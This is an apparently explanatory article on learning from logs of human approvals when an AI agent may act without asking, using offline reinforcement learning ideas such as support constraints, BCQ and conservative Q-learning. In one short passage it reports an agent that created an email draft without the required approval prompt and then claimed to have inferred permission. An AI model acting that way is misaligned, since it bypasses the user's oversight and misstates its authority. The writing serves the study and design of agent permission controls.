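# Keeping an AI agent's learned behaviour within what people have approved

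## What a record of human approvals contains

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It can search files, send email, run commands or book travel on a person's behalf. Many agents ask before taking certain actions, and the software around them logs each proposed action, the situation, and whether a person allowed or refused it. This log is the approval record. People who want fewer interruptions would like to use it to learn when the agent may act without asking. But the record covers only what the agent proposed, and a rule learned from it will eventually be applied to cases it doesn't cover. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, have worked for years on a closely related problem, which is how to learn a way of acting from a fixed set of data without being able to try actions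 out. How much of their work applies to permissions depends first on what an approval record contains.

### Where the prompt interrupts

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical agent as having a language model, a system prompt that defines its function, a memory and a set of tools. If a user asks it to book a flight, the agent works out that it needs a reservation tool and the user's name and date of birth, writes a plan (search for flights, provide payment details, book), and calls the tool with the data each step requires. It may find the dates in the request and the name in its memory, and stop only to ask for a credit card number.

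When the model proposes a tool call, such as sending a certain file to a certain address, a separate part of the software checks the call before it runs. *Agentao* (2026), which describes one such piece of software, defines this check as a function of the tool, the arguments, the state of the run and the permission rules in force. The function returns "allow", "prompt" or "deny", and a person sees a permission prompt only when it returns "prompt".

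Companies differ in which actions they require a person to approve. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, its office agent, Work, asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. Anthropic's *Use Cowork safely* describes a narrower guarantee, that its office agent, Cowork, needs explicit permission before it permanently deletes files. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval prompts of this kind in 15 of the 21 production systems they examined in April 2026.

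They also wrote that no deployed system trusted a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe, but that is out of date. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the coding agent Claude Code has a manual mode, which stops for the user's approval before most file edits, shell commands and network use, and an auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans now start in auto mode. A few actions still go to the user, but a month of auto mode will produce a record with far fewer human answers than a month of manual mode.

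The settings also do not reliably show which actions a person judged. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without an approval prompt, even though the relevant tool was set to "Needs approval". When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request.

### Terms from offline reinforcement learning

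*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets out the field's standard vocabulary. The paper does not discuss permissions, so its terms apply to an office agent only by analogy, though most fit well enough. The *situation* (the paper calls it the state) is everything that bears on the choice at a given moment, including the user's request, the files at hand and the steps taken so far. An *action* is one tool call with its arguments. A *policy* is a rule, usually learned, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A *reward* is a number that scores a single step.

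Since early steps affect later ones, a learner needs more than the immediate reward. The *Q-value* of an action is the estimated total future reward of taking it in a given situation and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}r_{t}\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \text{then follow }\pi\right]$$

Here *s* is the situation, *a* the action, π the policy, *r* the reward at each step up to *H*, and γ a discount factor, at most 1, that makes distant rewards count for less. 𝔼 is the average over possible outcomes. Deleting a folder might earn a good reward immediately because it frees space, but still have a low Q-value because a task later in the week needs the files.

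*Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a policy from a fixed dataset. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner can't try actions and see what happens. The *behaviour policy* is the policy that produced the recorded actions. Its *support* is the set of situation-action pairs that it produces with a probability above zero or, in practice, above some small stated threshold. A finite dataset shows only part of the support. For example, an action that an agent proposes once in a thousand times has about a two in three chance of being absent from a record of 400 proposals.

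Levine and colleagues write that offline learning is fundamentally about "what if" questions. To improve on the recorded behaviour, a policy has to act differently, so the learner must estimate the results of actions it has rarely or never seen. Errors in those estimates are called extrapolation error. Levine and colleagues set aside the case where the data contain no trace of the good actions, because no offline method can be expected to find them.

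An agent with a permission prompt has the advantage that it can ask. Levine and colleagues reproduce two theorems that indicate how much asking can help. They concern a learner that imitates correct choices and errs at a fixed rate in situations like those in its data. If the dataset is fixed, the best possible upper bound on the learner's total mistakes grows with the square of the task's length. If the learner can also get the correct choice in situations its own policy leads to, the bound grows only in proportion to the length. For a 50-step task and a 1 per cent error rate, the bounds are 25 mistakes and half a mistake, ignoring a constant factor. The theorems assume that the answers are correct, but people at permission prompts make mistakes, so the comparison is only suggestive for approvals.

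### The record as a dataset

In one of the tutorial's examples, which uses hospital data, the recorded actions are treatments that physicians selected. In an approval record, the agent selects each action and the person only approves or blocks it. The behaviour policy is therefore the agent, meaning the model with the instructions and tools it had at the time, and the data include proposals that the person thought bad. If the company switches to a new model, the behaviour policy changes even though the person's standards stay the same.

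For a sense of what an actual entry looks like, Anthropic's monitoring documentation for Claude Code is useful. When the program settles a permission, it can log the time, the tool's name, an identifier for the call, the word "accept" or "reject", and the source of the decision. The source field is there to separate human answers from automatic ones, and it does so imperfectly:

| Source | What it covers |
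|---|---|
| config | Decisions without a prompt, for instance from project settings, company policy, the permission mode or an earlier grant in the same session; the entry does not show which |
| hook | A decision by a script attached to the agent |
| user_permanent | "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule |
| user_temporary | A one-time yes, but also a grant of file edits or reads for the rest of the session |
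| user_abort | The person closed the prompt without answering; counts as a reject |
| user_reject | The person chose no |

The accept/reject column alone does not show whether a user who rejected a request objected to it or only wanted to close the window. Worse, it does not distinguish automatic entries from human ones, so a permission system trained on its own log will treat its past decisions as new evidence that people approve.

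Logs contain less detail about refusals than about approvals. Claude Code logs a tool's result only if the tool ran, and it includes the command in the decision entry only when someone has switched on detailed logging. According to Anthropic's documentation, Cowork logs the tool's name, the decision and its source for each permission decision, and puts the arguments in a separate entry for tools that have finished running. The record of a refused deletion may therefore show the tool's name and the word "reject" but not which file would have been deleted. The context of a refusal is easier to recover, because Cowork logs the user's prompt and links later entries to it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* likewise lists the original request, approval decisions and tool results among the contents of the logs for its coding agent, Codex.

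Offline reinforcement learning needs each entry to contain the situation, the action, the reward and the situation that came next. A refused action never happened, so the log can't show the situation it would have led to. A system can learn from many refused deletions how a person answers when the agent proposes to delete something, but not what the deletions would have done. The reward is missing too. One can score an allowed action 1 and a refused one 0, but the learner then predicts people's answers, not whether an action such as sending an email did any good. The log's only evidence of that is a flag for whether the tool ran without error.

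Even a complete entry may describe the action badly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show commands but not their effects on files. A request to run a script named setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts like this were a factor in 31 of the 290 reports the study analysed. If an entry records only the script's name and "accept", the command is correct, but a later reader can learn very little about what the person meant to permit, and even less if the person was clicking yes out of habit.

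### An office assistant with 400 decisions

Consider an imaginary office assistant that has asked its user for permission 400 times.

| Kind of action | Proposed | Allowed | Refused | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to a colleague | 300 | 300 | 0 | 100% |
| Edit in a project folder | 60 | 58 | 2 | 97% |
| File sent to an outside client | 30 | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| Deletion | 10 | 4 | 6 | 40% |

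The user allowed 386 of the 400 proposals, or 96.5 per cent. The rate is this high mainly because 300 of the proposals involved email, and she allowed all of them. She allowed 86 of the other 100.

All four kinds of action lie in the support, because the assistant proposed all four. Deletion lies there too, although she refused it more often than not. The *approved region* is a smaller set: the part of the support where people allowed the action often enough to meet a stated standard of evidence. If the standard is nine in ten, email and project edits belong to the approved region, and client files and deletions fall outside it. (A bare percentage ignores how many decisions lie behind it, so this standard is only a placeholder.)

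So an action that has been seen before has not necessarily been approved, and the difference matters as soon as someone borrows a method from offline reinforcement learning. One of the field's main remedies, the support constraint, lets a policy choose only actions within the support of the data. On this record, it would let the assistant delete files, because the record contains deletions. Removing the refusals first would not solve the problem, since the four approved deletions would remain and the evidence against deleting would be gone. The refusals have to stay in the data, marked as refusals.

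Two new requests now arrive. The assistant proposes to send the payroll file to an outside accountant, and to delete a shared folder.

Whether a request has a precedent depends on how it is described. If it is "a file sent to someone outside the company", there are 30 precedents, and the user allowed 24 of them. If it is "payroll data sent to an accountant", there are none, and an accountant is not a client. The table does not show which description is right. Almost any request has a precedent if the description is broad enough, but adding detail eventually makes every request new.

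Classed simply as a deletion, deleting the folder has ten precedents, four of them approved. This puts it inside the support (the range of cases the record covers) but outside the approved region. If the four approvals were for deleting the assistant's own abandoned drafts, they have little bearing on a folder that other people use. A finer description that separates these kinds of deletion puts this one outside both the support and the approved region.

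### Knowledge and authority

Even if the record were a hundred times longer and a system could predict the user's answer about the payroll file with near certainty, she still would not have given that answer. Whether a system can predict what would happen, or what a person would say, is a question of knowledge, and it is separate from whether the person has authorised the action.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes evidence from authority. Authority is the scope of resources someone may access and of effects they may produce. A grant delegates part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions, and an approval is an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. Evidence can guide the agent within a grant but cannot widen it. In the paper's example, a user permits an agent to send a summary to a partner's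 contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, which settles a choice the user had already permitted. A document the agent retrieves contains an instruction to copy Bob in as well, but that would be a new disclosure, which the document cannot authorise. For the payroll file, a directory can likewise establish who the accountant is, and the 24 earlier approvals may suggest that the user would agree, but neither is a grant.

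Offline reinforcement learning addresses only what an agent knows. The formal model in Levine and colleagues consists of situations, actions, the probabilities of what follows, a starting point, a reward and a discount factor. It has no term for who may permit what. Treating a missing permission as a negative reward would not solve this, because a learner trades rewards against each other, and a large enough benefit elsewhere is not supposed to make up for a lack of permission.

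Approval records carry some authority, because some entries grant permission within a scope. At a prompt from Mistral's Work, "Continue" approves one action, while "Always allow" pre-authorises the function for the session. "Always allow" creates a *standing rule*, a lasting instruction for a whole class of actions, so the agent doesn't need to predict whether the user would approve calls that fall under it. Zhou and Zhang accept such reuse as long as the new call stays within the scope of the earlier decision and its conditions still hold. However, the person who clicked may lack the authority to grant that permission. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes an organisation-wide setting that is off by default. Unless it is turned on, Cowork ignores members' saved "always allow" choices for tools that can change things. If the office assistant's user is a payroll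 clerk, the decision to let salary data leave the company may belong to her manager, even if the clerk would approve it.

Wu and colleagues argue that agents handle more data than people can reasonably evaluate, so a system must decide on their behalf. Wang and colleagues hold that intent can only come from the human, and that no model can resolve some ambiguities because the prompt never contained the necessary information. Both can be right, because people may authorise a system in advance to predict what they would approve. Zhou and Zhang allow for this when the adaptation stays within a bounded set of actions. Someone who knowingly picks auto mode has given roughly this kind of authorisation. However accurate the reviewing model's decisions are, they get their authority from the user's choice, and only within the bounds the user set.

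The office assistant's user has made no such choice, so the assistant should ask her about both requests. If she says yes to deleting the folder, and it is hers to delete, the assistant is authorised to delete it. But four earlier deletions are still very little evidence of what her colleagues will miss.

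## Why unseen actions look good, and how restricting choice helps

The office assistant's record contains no example of sending a payroll file to an accountant. A scoring model trained on the record will still give that action a score, because a neural network returns a number for any input. The score may be much too high or much too low, and an assistant that always takes the highest-scoring action will be misled mostly by scores that are too high. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) showed how badly such extrapolation errors can mislead a learner. It proposed restricting the policy to actions that resemble those in the data, an approach that a lot of later work builds on.

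### Three sources of error

The trouble starts with the way a learner estimates Q-values. For each recorded situation *s*, action *a*, reward *r* and next situation *s′*, Q-learning, the standard method, repeatedly moves its estimate for (*s*, *a*) towards a target:

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The reward comes from the data. The second term is the learner's current estimate of the best it can do from the next situation. The maximum covers every action available there, whether or not anyone ever took it.

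Fujimoto and colleagues trace the errors in that term to three causes. One is missing data, because the estimate can be arbitrarily bad if the dataset has nothing close to the pair (*s′*, *a′*).

Another is model bias, which arises when the data contain a pair too few times to show how often each outcome follows. The office assistant's user allowed four deletions. If one deletion in ten breaks something for a colleague, there is a 66 per cent chance that all four went smoothly, and a learner would then treat deletion as harmless.

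The last cause is training mismatch. A learner fits its estimates to the data in proportion to how often each kind of entry occurs. If the record contains 300 emails and ten deletions, emails get thirty times the weight of deletions in training, so a new policy that deletes more often than the old one relies on estimates that got little weight. Giving rare entries more weight helps only with actions that appear in the record.

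Good data do not prevent this. In the appendix, Fujimoto and colleagues describe a toy problem with two situations and two actions, A and B. B earns a reward of 1 in the first situation, and nothing else earns a reward. The data show only the best behaviour, which is B in the first situation and A in the second. An older method estimates an action's value from recorded uses of the same action. Its only example of B is the one that earned the reward, so it gives B the same high value in both situations and chooses it in both. An assistant could make the same mistake with "send" if its data showed only emails sent to colleagues.

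### Picking the highest score

Errors in the estimates need not be optimistic on average. They become optimistic when the learner takes a maximum.

Suppose an agent can choose among 23 actions. Three of them are in the data, and their estimated values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 are about right. The other 20 are unseen. Each is truly worth 0.3, and its estimate is 0.3 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Any one of these estimates has only a 16 per cent chance of exceeding 0.6. But the largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

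$$0.3+1.87\times0.3\approx0.86$$

In about 97 per cent of cases, at least one unseen action looks better than the best recorded one, and the agent takes it. That action is actually worth 0.3, half the 0.6 the agent would have got from the recorded one.

The best-looking unseen action tends to score higher when there are more unseen actions to choose from. With five, it would score about 0.65 on average, and with a hundred, about 1.05. An agent that can think of more ways to do a task therefore has more chances to find one that its scoring model overrates.

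When a task has many steps, the inflated number also becomes part of the target for the step before. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, write this as an inequality. If ζ is the total error after round *k* of learning and δ is the error that the round itself adds, then

$$\zeta_k(s,a)\le\delta_k(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right]$$

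If each round can add an error of 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the bound on the total error is 10. That is a worst case, but learned values do sometimes grow without limit. The problem has persisted since 2019, and *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes overestimated values outside the support as the field's main challenge.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the same overestimation can be useful because the agent tries the overrated action, sees the result, and corrects its estimate. An offline learner can't make this correction because it learns from a fixed dataset and never tries the action.

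Suppose the score is the predicted chance that the user would allow an action. The assistant thinks of 23 ways to get a document to an accountant. Three resemble requests she has answered before, and they score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The other 20 use tools or recipients that don't appear in the record, and she would allow each of them 30 per cent of the time. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the top score averages about 0.84 instead of 0.86. The assistant still nearly always picks one of the new actions, which she would refuse 70 per cent of the time.

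If the assistant shows the user the action first, her refusal is recorded and the error in the action's score shrinks. The error goes uncorrected if the assistant runs the action without asking because the action scored highly.

Part of the problem is milder for approvals. A model that predicts yes or no learns from real answers, so its errors do not feed into its own training targets as errors in Q-values do. They would if a developer trained it to estimate approval over a whole task. With any noisy score, though, picking the highest-scoring action tends to favour actions whose scores are too high. Only testing a real permission model can show how noisy its scores are on unseen actions.

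### Experiments on a hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward. They used DDPG, an algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their Q-values. In each experiment, one agent collected data and a second learned from it without ever controlling the robot.

| Experiment | Data | What happened to the second agent |
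|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | A million steps from the first agent's whole training, with a lot of random noise added to its actions | Its value estimates were highly unstable and it performed poorly, although the data were large and varied |
| Concurrent | Both agents trained at the same time on the same data, which only the first collected | It did much worse than the first agent in every trial |
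| Imitation | A million steps from an expert, meaning an agent that had finished training | Its value estimates quickly diverged and it failed to learn |

The concurrent experiment is the most informative of the three because both agents used the same algorithm and data. They started with different policies, and only the first agent's actions went into the dataset. The first agent therefore tried the actions it overrated and recorded the results, while the second agent's mistakes went untested.

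Expert data produced such a bad failure because experts make few mistakes, which leaves little evidence in the data that the alternatives are bad. The office assistant's email record has the same weakness. The user allowed all 300 emails, so the record is good evidence that she would allow similar ones, but it contains no evidence about which emails she would refuse.

More data of the same kind did not help either. When Kumar and colleagues trained another standard algorithm on increasing amounts of expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the robot's actual returns stayed negative while the estimated values were enormous. But unconstrained learning often did well on data from a completely random policy. A random policy tries everything, so there are hardly any unseen actions to overrate. Both results fit the view that the damage comes from gaps in the data and has little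 to do with how good the recorded behaviour was.

### Batch-constrained Q-learning

The remedy changes what the maximum runs over. In the simplest version, for problems small enough to list every situation and action in a table, the target becomes

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'\,:\,(s',a')\in\mathcal{B}}Q(s',a')$$

where 𝓑 is the dataset, or batch. The learner considers only actions that someone took in situation *s′*. In the example with 23 actions, it compares 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and chooses the action worth 0.6.

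Fujimoto and colleagues proved two things about this rule for deterministic problems, in which the same action in the same situation always leads to the same result. First, a learner can calculate a policy's value without error, whatever the rewards are, if and only if every situation-action pair the policy reaches is in the data. One example of each pair is enough. Second, the rule finds the best policy that stays within the data, so from any recorded situation that policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy. It can do better because it can join the start of one recorded run to the end of another when both pass through the same situation. The second result also assumes that each run is recorded to its end and that the learner keeps sampling all of the data.

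If outcomes are partly random, the recorded frequencies have to match the true ones, and that may take infinitely many examples. Office work is partly random, since the same script can do different things on different days, and a user may allow an edit on Monday and refuse the same edit on Friday. So the guarantee does not cover the office assistant, even if it repeats only recorded actions.

A table is no use for a robot, whose joints can apply any force within a range, so that almost no action ever occurs twice. For such problems Fujimoto and colleagues built a version with neural networks, called BCQ, which works as follows:

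1. A generative model, trained on the recorded situations and actions, produces ten actions of the kind the behaviour policy took in the current situation.
2. A second network adjusts each of the ten slightly, within a fixed range, to raise its estimated value.
3. A Q-network scores the adjusted actions, and the policy takes the one with the highest score.
4. During training, two Q-networks score each candidate for the next situation. The target gives a weight of 0.75 to the lower score and 0.25 to the higher. The networks tend to disagree where data are scarce, so this lowers the value of actions that lead into unfamiliar situations.

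With one sample and no adjustment, BCQ imitates the data. With unlimited samples and adjustments it turns back into ordinary Q-learning, extrapolation error included.

The tests of BCQ covered the three earlier experiments and a fourth, in which the data came from an expert that acted at random 30 per cent of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy in every task, and its value estimates stayed stable. In the fourth experiment it clearly outperformed the flawed expert. Plain imitation did best on the pure expert data.

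Two further tests support the explanation. Widening the range of adjustment on expert data lowered performance and made the value estimates less stable. Replacing the generative model with a policy trained to prefer actions on which four or ten Q-networks agreed gave stable values, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions. BCQ itself was somewhat fragile. After small changes to its settings, its values sometimes became unstable late in training on HalfCheetah, possibly because the generative model had started to produce actions unlike those in the data.

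Agents with tools usually choose from something more like a menu, and a later version of BCQ suits menus better. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, adapted it to Atari video games, where the player has a short list of moves. The generative model *G* now estimates the probability of every move on the list, and the policy considers only those that pass a relative threshold τ:

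$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a\,:\,G(a\mid s)/\max_{\hat a}G(\hat a\mid s)>\tau}Q(s,a)$$

The researchers set τ to 0.3, so a move stays available if its probability is more than 30 per cent of the most common move's. They trained on ten million steps from a single, partly trained player in each of nine games. BCQ beat every other offline method in all nine, but in most it only matched the player that had produced the data, once that player's random moves were set aside. They called this closer to "robust imitation" than to real reinforcement learning. That would be a respectable result for a system meant to stay within what people have approved.

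### Density, sample and support constraints

BCQ's generative model can restrict a policy more than necessary. An action that the behaviour policy took one time in fifty may be well supported by the data, but ten samples from the model will usually miss it. Much of the work since 2019 has been on excluding unseen actions without also discouraging rare good ones.

Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, sort the common restrictions into three types. Write π for the learned policy, π_β for the behaviour policy and 𝓓 for the dataset. A *density constraint* keeps the learned policy's probabilities close to the old ones:

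$$D(\pi,\pi_\beta)\le\epsilon$$

Here *D* is some measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A *sample constraint* allows only actions recorded in that situation:

$$a\in\{a:(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}\}$$

A *support constraint* allows any action that the behaviour policy takes with more than a small probability, even if the particular dataset happens to have missed it:

$$a\in\{a:\pi_\beta(a\mid s)>\epsilon\}$$

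Suppose the old policy took a good action, worth 0.9, 5 per cent of the time and a poor one, worth 0.3, the rest of the time, for an average of 0.33. A density constraint that lets probabilities shift by at most ten percentage points can raise the good action's share to 15 per cent and the average to 0.39. A support constraint with a threshold of 1 per cent lets the policy take the good action every time and get 0.9. A sample constraint also allows this if the good action is in the data.

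Mao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If η is a policy's expected total reward and no single reward exceeds R_max, then under several common density constraints

$$\eta(\pi)\le\eta(\pi_\beta)+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

The learned policy can beat the average quality of the recorded behaviour only by a margin that depends on ε, however good the best recorded actions were. For long tasks, this margin is large. With γ at 0.99, it is smaller than the largest possible total reward only if √ε is below 0.005, which requires the two policies to be nearly identical. So the inequality proves that a very tight density constraint limits how much a policy can improve on the recorded behaviour, but we can conclude little from it about the looser constraints that people use in practice.

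Kumar and colleagues had made the case for support over density in 2019. If the behaviour policy acts almost at random, they pointed out, a policy with similar probabilities will act almost at random too, even when the data are good enough to learn something much better. They proved a bound on how far a constrained learner can end up from the best possible policy:

$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\left|V^{\pi_k}-V^{*}\right|\le\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[C(\Pi)\,\bar\delta+\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\alpha(\Pi)\right]$$

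*V* is the expected total reward from a situation, and Π is the set of policies the constraint allows. *C*(Π) measures how far those policies can depart from the data, and δ̄ is the estimation error averaged over the data, using the allowed policy with the largest error in each situation. α(Π) measures what the learner loses because the best policy may lie outside the set. A larger Π increases *C* and reduces α. A support constraint controls both with a single threshold. Raising it keeps the policy closer to the data but may exclude more good actions.

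Their algorithm, BEAR, approximates a support constraint by comparing a few actions from the learned policy with a few from the data, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. With only four or five samples, the statistic depends mainly on whether the two sets cover the same range of actions, and much less on how often each action occurs. On data from a mediocre policy, which Kumar and colleagues consider the most realistic case, BEAR beat both BCQ and unconstrained learning by large margins. BCQ mostly performed about as well as plain imitation on that data, and it did poorly on random data. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the statistic with a standard measure of density, BEAR's results on the mediocre data got worse.

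Later comparisons are less flattering to BEAR. D4RL is a standard set of offline datasets, scored so that 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 an expert. Averaging the results that Mao and colleagues report for seven algorithms gives:

| Algorithm | Constraint | Running and hopping (15 datasets) | Mazes (6 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | density | 67.5 | 20.0 |
| AWAC | density | 65.0 | 22.0 |
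| OneStep | sample | 69.4 | 18.8 |
| IQL | sample | 68.9 | 65.4 |
| BCQ | support | 64.5 | 23.8 |
| BEAR | support | 38.8 | 23.7 |
| SPOT | support | 76.0 | 59.9 |

The type of constraint predicts rather little here. The best and the worst algorithms on the running and hopping tasks both use a support constraint, and the two sample-constrained algorithms are far apart in the mazes. The labels are open to dispute as well. Mao and colleagues class BCQ as a support method, while Kumar and colleagues say that it implicitly constrains density. (Mao and colleagues also count conservative Q-learning, which lowers the scores of unseen actions, as a density method.)

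A support constraint depends on an accurate estimate of the support. A finite dataset does not include the behaviour policy's probabilities, so the learner has to model them, which Mao and colleagues regard as the main weakness of the approach. Sample constraints avoid this modelling, but they exclude good actions that are missing from the data. Mao and colleagues propose a neighbourhood constraint, which allows both recorded actions and actions close to them.

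### Support-only and adjustable constraints

Even methods meant to keep an agent within the behaviour policy's support, the set of actions that policy might take, often favour the more common of those actions. SPOT, for example, adds a penalty that grows as the behaviour policy's probability for an action falls. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect on a small grid where the agent must alternate between moving right and down to reach a goal. The behaviour policy became less likely to choose the correct move as it got closer to the goal, and a density-constrained learner copied this decline. SPOT did well at first but broke down once the wrong moves became more common than the correct ones.

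Their alternative puts a step at the threshold. The learner maximises

$$Q(s,a)+\lambda\,\mathbb{1}\left[\pi_\beta(a\mid s)>\epsilon\right]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 inside the support and 0 outside. Every action inside gets the same bonus λ, so within the support only the Q-value matters. On nine running and hopping datasets from D4RL this method averaged 90.9, against 85.9 for SPOT and 66.9 for BCQ. In the mazes it averaged 62.4, slightly better than SPOT and behind IQL. The step makes the method sensitive to small errors near the threshold, where a slightly wrong probability switches the whole bonus on or off. Gao and colleagues therefore estimated the probabilities with a diffusion model, a more accurate kind of generative model, and in many of their tests the method did poorly with the simpler kind that BCQ and SPOT use.

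Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, treat the types of constraint as settings on one dial. Their ideal policy has the form

$$\pi_\lambda(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}\;\pi_\beta(a\mid s)^{\lambda/\alpha}$$

where α controls how strongly the policy favours high values and λ is the dial. At λ = 0 the old probabilities drop out of the formula, and only the fact that training uses recorded actions keeps the policy within the support. At λ = α the method is a density constraint. As λ grows further, the policy approaches imitation.

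In the earlier decision between actions worth 0.9 and 0.3, the result depends heavily on λ. With α at 0.1, the policy takes the good action 99.8 per cent of the time at λ = 0, 95.5 per cent at λ = 0.1, 53 per cent at λ = 0.2, and under 6 per cent at λ = 0.3, which is close to the original 5 per cent.

During training, the algorithm typically raises λ early, when the value estimates are poor, and lowers it later. It averaged 89.2 on the same nine datasets and 72.0 in the mazes, where the best competing method reached 75.1. Han and colleagues also used NeoRL2, a set of seven simulated tasks from areas such as industrial control and healthcare, with practical difficulties such as delays and limited data. The recorded behaviour averaged 60.9 on these tasks. Five of the seven older methods they compared did worse, and their own averaged 73.2. When tasks have such practical difficulties, a policy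 learned offline can easily be worse than the behaviour it learned from.

They also found a failure that matters for any support constraint. On two datasets from a simulated walking robot, one of their two models of the behaviour policy gave high probabilities to actions they had deliberately distorted. The constraint was working, but it treated unseen actions as familiar.

Researchers still disagree about whether to penalise departures from the data or rule them out. *LASER* (2026) notes that a penalty on distance may fail to prevent unseen actions or may limit improvement, depending on the distance used. *ReFORM* (2026) avoids the penalty by training a generative model to turn random noise into the kinds of action recorded in the data, and letting a second model change only the noise, within its permitted range. With a penalty, the strength that keeps a policy closest to the data is not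 necessarily the one that earns the most reward, according to *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). People who tune for reward will therefore tend to choose a looser constraint than people who tune for staying within the data.

### From robot joints to tool calls

These experiments used simulated control tasks and video games, not language-model agents or permissions, and the proofs concern mathematical models of decision problems. Applying the constraints to approvals is therefore an argument by analogy, and some parts of it are stronger than others.

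The central idea carries over well. An agent that searches for the highest predicted approval will find the predictor's mistakes, but it will find fewer if it can choose only actions the record covers. This restriction doesn't require estimating rewards, which approval records lack. The record can determine which actions the agent may take without asking, and the agent can choose among them however it already does.

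Refused actions have to be removed from the approval record before it is used to restrict the agent's choices, because the record's support includes whatever the agent proposed often enough, even if the user refused it. For example, when a user wants more disk space, an assistant might propose deleting files eight times in ten and moving them to an archive twice in ten. The user refuses most of the deletions and allows every move. Under the rule from the Atari experiments, with τ at 0.3, deletion stays available and archiving does not, since archiving's probability relative to deletion's is only 0.25. A density constraint would be worse, because it would push a new policy to delete about as often as the old one tried to.

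For approvals the menu should be the approved region, which in the same notation is something like

$$\{a:\pi_\beta(a\mid s)>\epsilon\ \text{ and the answers for }(s,a)\text{ meet the approval standard}\}$$

The second condition removes deletion from the menu. A lower threshold would let archiving back in, at the price of relying on fewer answers.

The form of the actions causes more trouble. A robot's action is a vector, a short list of numbers such as the force on each joint, and a small change in the numbers usually makes a small change in the movement. BCQ's adjustments depend on this. A tool call is text, and changing one character in an email address can send a payroll file to a stranger. BEAR's statistic also needs a measure of how similar two actions are, and there is no agreed measure for tool calls that reflects which differences matter to people.

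Support is awkward to define for text because a language model normally gives every possible string some probability above zero, so a strict support constraint would exclude nothing. A threshold on whole strings would exclude nearly everything. If each of the 100 words in an email has a probability of one half, that exact email has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The threshold has to apply to classes of action, such as "email to a colleague" or "file sent to an outside client". This brings back the problem of how broadly to describe a request, since a class that is too broad will let in unseen actions, just as a bad generative model does.

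Permissions also need a stricter constraint than most of these algorithms impose. Han and colleagues apply theirs on average over all the situations in the data, because a separate limit for each situation would be impractical, and BEAR does the same. A policy can meet such an average and still do something unprecedented in one situation out of a thousand, such as deleting a user's shared folder. That would barely change a benchmark score based on average reward, but the user would still have lost the folder. BCQ's menu version is a better model for a permission check because it rules out actions one at a time.

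Permissions are easier in another respect, because an assistant can ask the user. A robot that may not try an unseen action loses whatever reward the action would have brought, so much of the research since BCQ has tried to make constraints less conservative. If an assistant's constraint is too tight, the user only has to answer an extra prompt, and if they say yes, the action gets its first entry in the record.

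## Giving unseen actions low scores

Support constraints limit which actions a policy may choose. Another approach, called pessimism, lets the policy choose any action but gives low scores to actions with little data behind them. The best-known version is conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. CQL doesn't need a model of the behaviour policy, which is the weak point of support constraints, and it adds only about 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm.

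### The training objective

An ordinary learner fits each Q-value to a target *y*, the recorded reward plus the discounted value of what follows. CQL adds two terms to that fit:

$$\min_Q\;\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\;-\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}[Q(s,a)]\;+\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\left[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\right]$$

- The first term is the average score of the actions that the current policy π would choose in the recorded situations. Minimising it pushes those scores down.
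- The second is the average score of the recorded actions. Because of the minus sign, minimising it pushes those scores up.
- The third is the usual squared error.

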